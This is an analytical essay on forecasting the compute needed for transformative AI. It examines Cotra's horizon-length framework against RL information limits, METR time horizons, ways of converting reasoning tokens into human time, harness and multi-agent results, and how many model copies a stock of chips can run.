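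In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for early reasoning models. For tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do, which took people about an hour and a half, he guessed 1 million output tokens. If pretraining provides 3 bits per token, RL provides at least 30,000 times less information per token at the shorter length and at least 3 million times less at the longer one.

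| Tokens per rollout | Most bits per token in RL | Pretraining gives more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.003 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 (estimated average for R1-Zero) | 0.00025 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million |

Ord estimates that pretraining supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of training as reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run falls within that range. Its 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits in 100,000 GPU-hours, or 53 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining the same model supplied about 17 million bits per GPU-hour, about 300,000 times as many.

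Even 1 bit per rollout is optimistic, because a pass-or-fail score conveys a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits from each rollout, so training a fairly competent model to be highly reliable takes a lot of compute.

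Ord presents the figures in his range as ceilings on what a model could learn, though people have since repeated the range as a measure of how inefficient RL is at improving models. In pretraining, a model may learn far less than the ceiling. Developers can also give partial credit. A score with 32 bits of precision could in theory convey 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also much more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

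The R1-Zero run raised the model's accuracy on the AIME exam about fivefold, though all its reward scores would fit in about 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes, counting 3 bits per token.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes the bits-per-token argument to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and tries to explain why RL works so well anyway. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. The essay argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of pretraining's bits concern tokens that hardly affect it. Training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token. If bits per token were what mattered, this should work far better than RL, but according to the essay it works worse.

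That comparison is the best evidence against reading Ord's range as a cost multiplier, because both methods can use the same text. But the essay gives no experimental results for the comparison and describes itself as speculative.

Ord's similar explanation is that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth but does little for breadth. DeepMind found that training its Atari system on one game usually interfered with learning another. Ord therefore expects newer models to show fewer of the surprising abilities that turned up in GPT-3 and GPT-4 after release. The essay also claims that RL doesn't generalise far, and uses this to explain why the abilities of reasoning models are so uneven.

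Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also estimates from benchmark results that OpenAI's reasoning models typically needed 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replied that the data on RL scaling are thin. Even if extra RL brings poor returns, showing that long tasks are the cause would require comparing the cost of training with the length of the tasks.

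### The predicted cost of a 16-hour task

METR's time horizons show how long those tasks have become. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person around five hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours".

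These figures are rough, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had often estimated how long a person would need instead of timing someone. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

On the simplest reading of the framework, a model with a 16-hour time horizon needs an effective horizon length of 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds. For a network that uses 1e11 parameters per token and processes about five tokens per subjective second, F is about 1e12 FLOP. With K at 1,700, the value in Cotra's video game example, the formula gives 1e12 × 57,600 × 1,700 × (1e11)^0.8, or about 6e28 FLOP. The largest published estimates of training compute are about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 120 times less, which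 would be enough for an effective horizon length of only eight minutes.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. A network with a tenth of the parameters would need only 1e27 FLOP, twice the largest published estimate. Using the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of 16 hours reduces the requirement by a factor of three. Anthropic may also have used more than 5e26 FLOP. Still, the formula seems to require perhaps 2 to 100 times as much compute as anybody is known to have used.

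### How much better algorithms could explain

The formula assumes 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster has to allow for six years of improvement before calling this a failure. Cotra assumed that the requirement for medium horizons would halve every two years, which would make algorithms about 8 times as efficient over that period and shrink a 120-fold shortfall to about 15-fold. But Astral Codex Ten reports that her rate was much too low. At the corrected rate of threefold a year, the improvement is about 730-fold, which more than covers the shortfall.

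METR's results therefore refute the horizon prediction only when it is combined with Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, which everybody already agrees was wrong.

However, researchers measured the faster rate by comparing how much compute different models needed for similar results. They didn't measure how many hour-long attempts a model needs to learn an hour-long skill. If the measured rate includes gains from models learning long tasks by training on short ones, then a forecaster who cites it is defending long horizons with evidence against them.

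R1-Zero gives a more direct test because DeepSeek published the number of rollouts. If P counts only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses per token, K × P^α is about 480 billion data points. R1-Zero had 5.3 million rollouts, around 90,000 times fewer. Threefold progress a year from mid-2020 to the end of 2024 would account for a factor of about 140, which leaves a factor of more than 600 unexplained.

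### What pretraining had already taught

The most obvious explanation is that R1-Zero started from V3, which had already learned most of what R1-Zero needed. The formula's figure of 480 billion data points is for an untrained network. V3 had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with feedback after each one, so RL only had to adjust it.

A good starting point also makes each rollout more informative. If a model has a 15% chance of answering a question correctly, 16 attempts will include at least one right answer about 93% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2% of the time, and nearly all the compute spent generating answers is wasted. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* credits Patel with the point that pretraining first has to raise the success rate to a useful level.

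According to the essay, this is why developers now put so much effort into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL. Internet text contains few examples of a program using tools to complete long tasks. Developers therefore train the model to predict data that resemble the behaviour they want, which provides a signal on every token, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to take over. Older RL systems had to learn from scores alone. The essay gives the example of Atari games, which a person picks up in minutes but these systems needed enormous amounts of play to learn.

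Part of Cotra's prediction still holds under this explanation, because a 16-hour rollout takes 16 times as much compute as a one-hour rollout. But the extra length applies to a few million lessons instead of hundreds of billions. For the network in the example above, 5.3 million rollouts of 16 subjective hours would take about 3e23 FLOP to generate and 9e23 more to train on. The total of 1.2e24 FLOP is about 0.25% of the compute used in the largest published training runs.

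Nobody has published evidence that 5 million rollouts would be enough for 16-hour tasks, and the compute needed could be considerably higher if Ord is right about breadth. If skills carry over so poorly that a model needs a separate run of this size for each of 1,000 kinds of work, the total is 1.2e27 FLOP, more than twice the largest published estimate. In that case task length would again matter a great deal, because 1,000 runs with rollouts as short as R1-Zero's would take only about 1.7e25 FLOP.

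### Long tasks made of short ones

The calculation for METR's tasks also treated time horizon and effective horizon length as the same thing, but task length is only one influence on effective horizon length. In the passage of her report that the AI Futures Project quotes, Cotra also lists how noisy the available signals are, how random an action's consequences are, and whether rare situations matter a lot. A long task can still consist of short pieces that the model can learn separately.

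Cotra now thinks most very long tasks can be split into shorter ones. She points out in Planned Obsolescence that people can hardly split up an hour spent debugging one failing test, because each action depends on everything that came before. A day's work is somewhat easier to divide, and a month's work usually benefits from a written plan and from being divided among several people. She compares many long software projects to a school test with 100 questions, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. If that were completely true, an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work could keep making progress on a project of any size.

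She doesn't expect it to be completely true. People who work on one part of a project still benefit from understanding the whole, and splitting a six-month project into parts that people can do without that understanding might take two months. But even two months is far less than the 32 years at the top of her long-horizon band. If the longest indivisible pieces of most projects last a few days, the right anchor is the medium one, which runs from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks.

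This is a good argument against the long-horizon anchor but a poor explanation of METR's results so far. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how quickly a large team could finish it, which leaves out work that can be done in parallel. Cotra says that teams and individuals would take very similar amounts of time on the tasks in METR's suite, which ran up to about 20 hours. Models have therefore learned to do tasks of several hours that people can't divide.

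### Work that a computer can check

Developers can also give a model feedback sooner by scoring its progress during the task. Cotra gave Filan the example of making coffee. A model could get one reward when the coffee is in the cup, or a smaller one for each step, such as reaching the kitchen and putting the pot on. Software suits this approach well, because a program can run hundreds of tests and report how many pass.

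Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates how much such checks help in software engineering (SWE). For tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, it estimates that the task length at which models succeed half the time is about 20 times METR's figure, and possibly more than 100 times. The author had expected a factor of about 4. With a budget similar to what a person would cost, public models in March 2026 could complete tasks between a month and several years long. The tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

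These estimates come largely from one researcher's own trials. Two were software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. The models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor. They did much worse at improving an AI system that people had already optimised heavily, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by tweaking settings. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

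Part of the 20-fold difference may arise because people and models can easily divide these tasks. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the tasks' real horizon may be a few days or a week. On this view, models do well on them partly because the work is easy to delegate, not only because developers can use RL on it.

Checks could help during training, by letting a developer score more attempts and score them sooner, and during use, by letting the finished model write its own tests, notice its mistakes and keep going until the tests pass. Only the first effect bears on how much compute training takes. One way to separate the two is to look at tasks that the developer can check reliably during training but the model cannot check while it works. Redwood Research believes that models do far worse on these than on tasks they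 can check themselves, and only a little better than on tasks nobody can check easily. If that is right, most of the benefit comes from self-correction during use, which uses inference compute. R1-Zero also learned maths without any checks along the way, since DeepSeek scored only the final answer.

Cotra's prediction has been tested much less on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research finds that judgment is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, and that it doesn't carry over well from one field to another. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a time horizon of a third to a half of METR's figure. Such slow progress could occur because training with long feedback takes a lot of compute, or because developers have few good ways to score the work, in which case more compute wouldn't help.

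Calendar time limits training on some tasks. Cotra told Filan that a developer can often train on 100 million examples in about 1,000 successive steps by processing 100,000 at a time. If each step had to wait a month for a real project to succeed or fail, 1,000 steps would take 83 years, however many chips the developer had. A developer who wants to train a model on such projects has to score something that can be measured much earlier, and the model will learn to do well on that score whether or not the projects succeed.

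## Converting chains of thought into brain-equivalent time

The calculation for METR's 16-hour tasks treated an hour of human work as 3,600 subjective seconds for the model. Cotra defined the subjective second for other uses, and it is unclear how many pass while a model generates a chain of thought.

### A unit made for reading

Cotra defined a language model's subjective second as the time it takes to process 3 or 4 words, because people read about that many in a second. Counting in words makes the comparison independent of hardware speed. In one of her examples, quoted by Epoch AI, a model uses 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. It therefore does about as much computation per subjective second as a person does.

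The definition suits pretraining because the text comes from outside the model and has a fixed length, so a forecaster can compare a person and a model on the same data. It suits chains of thought less well because their length can vary. If a developer trains a model to reason in half as many words, the chain takes half as many subjective seconds, even if the steps and the answer are the same. People don't think at reading speed either, since someone can stare at a chess position for ten minutes and take in almost no new data.

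For some purposes, the choice of unit makes no difference. In Cotra's formula, F × H is the compute for one data point. If we redefine the subjective second to cover twice as many tokens, F doubles, H halves and the product stays the same. A model that uses 1e11 parameters per token needs about 1e16 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens, however many subjective seconds we count them as. The choice matters when a forecaster takes F from the brain or H from a person's working hours, because those numbers are already based on human seconds.

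### One chain on several clocks

Suppose a model uses a 50,000-token chain of thought to solve one problem from the AIME, which gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At three quarters of a word per token, the chain has 37,500 words.

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong essay about how many AGIs the first developer to build them could run, lists several rates for converting those words into human time. People type about 52 words a minute and read about 238. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute. Davidson used 10 tokens a second as a deliberately high figure for everything a person writes, thinks and says.

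The alternative is to divide the chain's 1e16 FLOP by the brain's computation per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith found estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second plausible.

| Clock | Rate | Time for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 words a minute | 12 hours |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 tokens a minute | 8.3 hours |
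| Reading (Cotra) | 3 to 4 words a second | 2.6 to 3.5 hours |
| Writing, thinking and speaking (Davidson) | 10 tokens a second | 1.4 hours |
| A student solving the same problem | – | 12 minutes |
| Brain compute, middle estimate | 1e15 FLOP per second | 10 seconds |
| Brain compute, plausible range | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second | 17 minutes to 0.1 seconds |

The longest and shortest times differ by a factor of about 400,000. Even with the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, converting by typing speed gives a time over 4,000 times as long as converting by compute.

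The word-based clocks don't depend on the size of the network, so they give the same time for 50,000 tokens from a model with a billion parameters as from one with a trillion. The compute clock gives the larger model a thousand times as long, regardless of the tokens' content. For a brain of 1e15 FLOP per second, the reading and compute clocks would agree only if each token took about 2e14 FLOP, a thousand times as much as in the example.

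*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives typical figures for a state-of-the-art model of its time, 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token and about 50 tokens a second when each token depends on the last. At that speed, the model in the example writes roughly ten times as fast as a person reads, while doing 1% of the brain's estimated computation per second. Whether it thinks faster or slower than a person therefore depends on whether speed is measured in text or computation per second.

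The choice of conversion rate greatly affects estimates of how much labour a stock of chips can supply. According to *Counting AGIs*, Davidson assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about as many chips as had trained it, with a capacity of 3e18 FLOP per second. At 1e12 FLOP per token, that makes 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 workers at his rate of 10 tokens a second each. Aschenbrenner's rate would give 1.8 million workers, and equating each worker with a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second would give 3,000. GPT-4 couldn't do most jobs, but a forecaster has to choose one of these rates for a system that can.

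### What the brain estimates measure

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates built up from the brain's mechanisms. The usual approach counts how often signals reach synapses and assigns some number of FLOP to each arrival. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. Neuroscientists haven't agreed on any figure.

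Cotra told Filan that her central estimate counts only synapses because the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons, so the computation inside a neuron would have to be over a thousand times that of one synapse to dominate the total. She expected the main objection to be that the brain is too mysterious and impressive for such a simple calculation, and must do more computation somewhere. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives a lower figure, calling 1e14 FLOP per second "a very conservative upper bound" on what AGI needs. One objection in reply is that the brain's operations are highly sparse, and that GPUs run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. At 1e14, the chain in the example corresponds to 100 seconds of brain time instead of 10.

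Better neuroscience would narrow the range without fixing the conversion, because Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He warns that this is not the number of FLOP per second equivalent to the brain. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only a steel one to study. Someone might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but the minimum could be much lower, and it isn't clear what it would mean for any number of bricks to be "equivalent" to the steel bridge.

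The 10 seconds in the table therefore mean that 1e16 FLOP would probably be enough for 10 seconds of brain-level work, with software that nobody has written. In the example, the model used the same 1e16 FLOP to do work that takes a student 12 minutes, or 72 times as long. The model isn't necessarily more efficient than the brain in general, because the student's brain was also handling vision, balance and other functions, and the comparison leaves out the training of both.

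### How much thinking a token carries

*Counting AGIs* has a term for the missing quantity, "capabilities per token". A value of 1 means that a token of the model's output does as much as a token of a person's thought or writing, and a value of 0.001 means that the model needs 1,000 times as many. The essay assumes a range of values without measuring any. (Its printed formula also divides by this term, which would give a less capable model more workers from the same chips. The essay's own example requires multiplying.)

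The evidence suggests that no single value works for every task. Ord's guess of 1 million tokens for o3 on a 90-minute task is about 11,000 tokens per minute of human work. Dividing Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute by that figure gives a value of about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.02 for the AIME example, at 4,200 tokens a minute.

If Ord's guess is roughly right, training on long tasks takes more compute than estimated earlier. The earlier estimate for 5.3 million rollouts of 16-hour tasks assumed that human work equals five tokens per second, or 300 a minute, and came to 0.25% of the compute used in the largest published training runs. At 11,000 tokens a minute, each rollout has 37 times as many tokens and the total rises to about 9%. That's still feasible, but changing the token rate alone raises the estimate by 1.6 OOM.

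Models can also do some tasks with no written reasoning. In 2025, Greenblatt tested this on maths problems that models had to answer immediately, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes at a 50% success rate. The human times are rough, because he had the model estimate them. On these problems, several minutes of human work correspond to zero reasoning tokens, so "capabilities per token" has no meaningful value. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero played Go at professional strength without search, though below the very best players, and professionals can think about a single move for minutes.

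Greenblatt also found that repeating the question several times in the prompt improved some models' answers. The repeats add no information, but they help because the network does more computation as it processes them. A word-based clock would count them only as extra reading.

Training can move work from the chain of thought into the parameters. *Counting AGIs* gives the example of a model asked who starred in a particular film. If the answer is already stored in the parameters, an efficient system gives it at once instead of wasting compute on hours of searching. The number of tokens needed for a task should therefore fall as models improve, even if a person still takes just as long to do it.

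On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach a score that GPT-5.2 later reached with 5 million. At human reading speed, those tokens convert to about 2,600 hours of thought for o4-mini and about 300 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much each, so it may have saved tokens partly by using more compute on each one. Price is an imperfect guide to compute, but the gap would probably be smaller if the conversion were based on compute instead of reading speed.

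The older model may have needed many of its 38 million extra tokens to reach the answer by a longer route, since a weaker model may need steps that a better one can skip. Some reasoning text is clearly padding, though, such as the repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues found in solutions their checker had overrated.

The only measure that avoids these problems is the time a skilled person needs for the same task, because it depends on the result rather than the text. But a failed chain has no obvious equivalent in human time, although the model used the same compute on it. A forecaster also can't use this measure to predict what longer reasoning will achieve, because the conversion requires already knowing what it achieved.

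### Chains that run side by side

If the system writes 64 chains for the same problem, it generates 3.2 million tokens and uses 6.4e17 FLOP. The compute clock rises from 10 seconds to nearly 11 minutes, and the reading clock from about 3 hours to between 170 and 220 hours. With enough chips to run the chains in parallel, the user still waits about 17 minutes, the same as for one chain, at 50 tokens a second per chain.

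Sixty-four students working in separate rooms for 12 minutes each do nearly 13 hours of work in total, but none of them thinks for more than 12 minutes. If solving the problem takes an hour of building one idea on another, they may all fail where a single student with an hour would succeed.

Language models have the same limitation because each pass runs through a fixed sequence of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform, each dependent on the last. When the model writes a token, the next pass can build on that result. Widening the network or running a second, independent chain uses more FLOP without adding successive steps. A scaffold that lets agents read each other's results is partly sequential and partly parallel.

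Cotra made a similar distinction about training when she talked to Filan. If a model that classifies images gets feedback on only one answer in ten, it needs more images, but a developer can process them all at once. In her coffee example, the model has to reach the kitchen before it can put the pot on. Only the coffee task has a longer effective horizon in her sense; the image task is noisier. By the same reasoning, parallel chains add compute without adding subjective time, so a forecaster who knows only a system's total FLOP per answer can't convert that total into a duration.

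### What an anchor can still use

One comparison with the brain that seems worth keeping is to divide the FLOP a system uses on a task by the seconds a skilled person needs for it, then compare the result with Cotra's figure of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

| System, at 2e11 FLOP per token | FLOP per second of human work |
|---|---|
| One 50,000-token chain on an AIME problem | 1.4e13 |
| Ord's guess for o3, 1 million tokens on a 90-minute task | 3.7e13 |
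| 64 chains on the AIME problem | 9e14 |
| 1,000 chains on the AIME problem | 1.4e16 |

On these assumptions, a single long chain uses far less computation than a brain would over the same working time, and Cotra allowed a transformative model ten times as much as the brain. Matching the brain's estimated rate takes dozens of parallel attempts, and matching Cotra's figure takes about 700. A model that uses 1e12 FLOP per token would need a fifth as many. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that long reasoning hadn't pushed the computation needed to run early reasoning models above what the framework predicted.

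Forecasters shouldn't put these results back into her formula as F. On the reading clock, F for this model is about 1e12. If a forecaster uses the table's 1.4e13 instead and leaves H unchanged, the formula implies 15 times as many parameters and about 130 times as much training compute, though the model's training hasn't changed. The error would be even larger for the systems with parallel chains.

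Cotra's unit still works for text that a model reads in pretraining. For text that a model writes to itself, forecasters would do better to drop the unit and separately record the FLOP used in the whole attempt, the length of the longest serial chain, and the time a skilled person would need. The FLOP count measures the compute used for a rollout or an answer without any reference to the brain. It doesn't convert to either of the other two quantities at a fixed rate, and any anchor that assumes it does can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

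## Whether transformative AI must be one trained model

Cotra's formula gives the compute needed to train one model. If developers don't have to build transformative AI as one model, the formula doesn't determine when it becomes affordable. Cotra never claimed that they have to build it that way.

### What Cotra assumed

She defined transformative AI by its effects, partly to avoid debates about whether it would be a single program or something more like a "distributed industrial revolution", as she put it to Filan. When she estimated the cost of a single model, she started by picturing a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, quickly and cheaply as a person. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy, but probably more than was needed.

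A project that can afford to train a single transformative model, and also has the data and training environments, therefore has at least one way to build transformative AI, and a forecaster can estimate its cost. Other ways might take less compute, so the date forecast from this estimate is only a soft upper bound. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also thought her model gave too much probability to early dates, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She thought it gave too little to late ones, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes.

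Karnofsky used Cotra's dates only as bounds. He thought it more likely that "some combination of AIs" would automate enough of science and technology, without a single "master run".

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already argued at length for such a combination. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform different tasks, including developing new services. On this view, a collection that can produce a competent system for any task that comes up is generally intelligent as a whole, even if no single system in it is. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that comprehensiveness plays the same role in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as generality does in AGI.

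Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, treats research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating the tasks of AI research improves AI technology, which makes it easier to automate more tasks. This process does not require a single agent that improves itself.

Training many services could take more or less compute than training one model, depending on how much the services have in common. In Cotra's formula, training compute grows with the parameter count to the power of 1.8. If 100 specialised models could replace one general model, and each needed a hundredth of its parameters, each would take about 1/4,000 as much compute to train, and all of them together about 1/40. But if each specialist needed half the general model's parameters, because drafting a contract and debugging a program both draw on broad knowledge, the 100 together would take about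 29 times as much compute.

Language models suggest that different tasks have a lot in common. Developers usually pretrain one large network and adapt it to many uses, which takes far less compute than training a separate network for each. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler looked back at his report and judged that its abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Many services exist, but a large number run on the same few base models.

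### One model under two harnesses

A system can do more than the model inside it when software gives the model tools and memory, different models work together, or many copies run at once. Of these, the effect of memory has the clearest recent measurement.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

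| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no further training, and the better run cost less. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Inference compute fell, so developers didn't get this gain by substituting it for training compute. A forecaster who adds up FLOP would record a much higher score from less compute.

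However, the harness may have restored an ability rather than added one. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. On this account, 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do on these games, and it scored lower with the official harness because it lost memory it had learned to use.

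OpenAI had tested the same two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Astra did better without the settings than Sol did with them, though on a different set of games. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

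One result suggests that harnesses can do much more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company was testing its own software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Extra software doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose best run had all its additional components switched off.

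Tools can also save compute by letting a model write programs to do some of its work. In a third harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added programs to fight guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened. An ordinary program can search a maze with far less arithmetic than a network that reasons through each route in text.

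### Teams of agents on equal budgets

Teams of agents often beat a single agent, but they also tend to use more compute. To find out whether working together helps, researchers have to give the single agent a similar amount of compute.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a team of independent agents lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%.

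The finance agents could study filings and news in parallel, while the planning tasks were mostly a short series of dependent steps. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and did the crafting. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On real software problems, every kind of multi-agent team did slightly worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps rather than tokens, so the budgets were only roughly equal. They report coordination overheads of 58% to 515%, so extra computation may account for some of the gain in finance.

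A simple model in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) helps explain why better agents gain less from discussion. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 20% of those that are right. If half the agents start out right, a round raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. If 70% start out right, it lowers accuracy by 5 points, because there are more right agents to mislead and fewer wrong ones to correct. At 60%, the two effects cancel out.

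The same paper shows that whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. In one of the studies it examines, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. A majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating scored 74.7% and used less compute than the debate. Across nine studies, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below single-agent systems that sampled repeatedly or had matched budgets.

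*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team, each given the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat the teams at every token budget except the smallest, where no design reasoned usefully.

Their theoretical explanation is that one agent's message to another uses only information the sender already has, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the sender's full context does. An agent that sees the whole context and uses it perfectly therefore can't gain from splitting the work. Real models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so a team may do better. The argument also doesn't apply when agents start with different information that no single agent could hold.

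Different models might complement each other more than copies of one model do, because copies seem especially likely to fail together. If two models each solve 60% of problems, the share that at least one of them solves is 84% when their failures are independent, but only 60% when they fail on the same problems. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) warns that agents can share failure modes and that naive ways of combining their answers can amplify errors.

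A compute forecast that counts inference compute therefore already includes most of what teams of agents add on these tests. The exception is work that divides well among agents, where their number can matter a great deal.

### Running hundreds of thousands of copies

Once a developer has trained a model, the same chips can run many copies of it. Suppose a training run takes 3e25 FLOP over 1e7 seconds, a little under four months. The chips must then perform 3e18 FLOP per second.

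The number of copies depends on the size of the network. This estimate assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, 1.5 FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes, and three times as much for each token it trains on. It adds 50% to the training total for tasks with longer horizons. The resulting network has 4.7e11 parameters and uses 7.1e11 FLOP per token. The chips can generate 4.2 million tokens per second, enough for 424,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each, the rate Davidson used for a human worker.

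Larger training runs allow more copies, but the number grows only with the square root of training compute, because each copy also takes more compute to run.

| Training FLOP | Parameters | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3e25 | 4.7e11 | 424,000 |
| 3e27 | 4.7e12 | 4.2 million |
| 3e29 | 4.7e13 | 42 million |
| 3e33 | 4.7e15 | 4.2 billion |

The arithmetic is sound, but the first row is probably too high for a reasoning model doing difficult work. Ord's guess for o3 came to about 11,000 tokens per minute of human work, or 183 per second. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 23,000 people. Chips also do less arithmetic per second when generating text than in pretraining. If they ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, the number of people would fall to 2,300.

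Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs but need only a few dozen to run one instance. A developer with 30,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances at 30 GPUs each. Reaching 424,000 copies would require each instance to handle 424 separate pieces of work at once.

Even a few thousand extra workers could be valuable, and an employer can't copy a trained engineer. But the calculation only gives the amount of work the chips can do, not how difficult that work can be. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. In larger teams, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. Thousands of copies can serve customers separately, but they may get in each other's way when they work on the same program.

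The workforce would be even larger under Cotra's own estimates. If a project trained her medium-horizon model with 3e34 FLOP in the same four months, its chips could run 300 billion copies at 1e16 FLOP per second each. Better algorithms would greatly reduce the training compute, and therefore the number of chips. If 12 halvings brought training down to 7e30 FLOP and each copy took the same compute to run, the chips could still run about 70 million copies. In her scenario, developers would have trouble affording the training long before they ran short of workers, so a weaker model with fewer copies might be enough if the important work could be divided.

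### AI research as a sequence of runs

A weaker model could matter most in AI research, because it could help build a stronger one. A developer would train a model that is useful for research, run copies of it, carry out the experiments they propose, and use the results to train the next model. The compute behind transformative AI would then be spread across these steps.

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 1e27 FLOP, and a transformative model would need 1,000 times as much effective compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the developer can train the transformative model in 2.8 years, with a final run of about 5e28 FLOP. If the existing model doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year, it takes 1.9 years and the final run needs only 1.5e28 FLOP.

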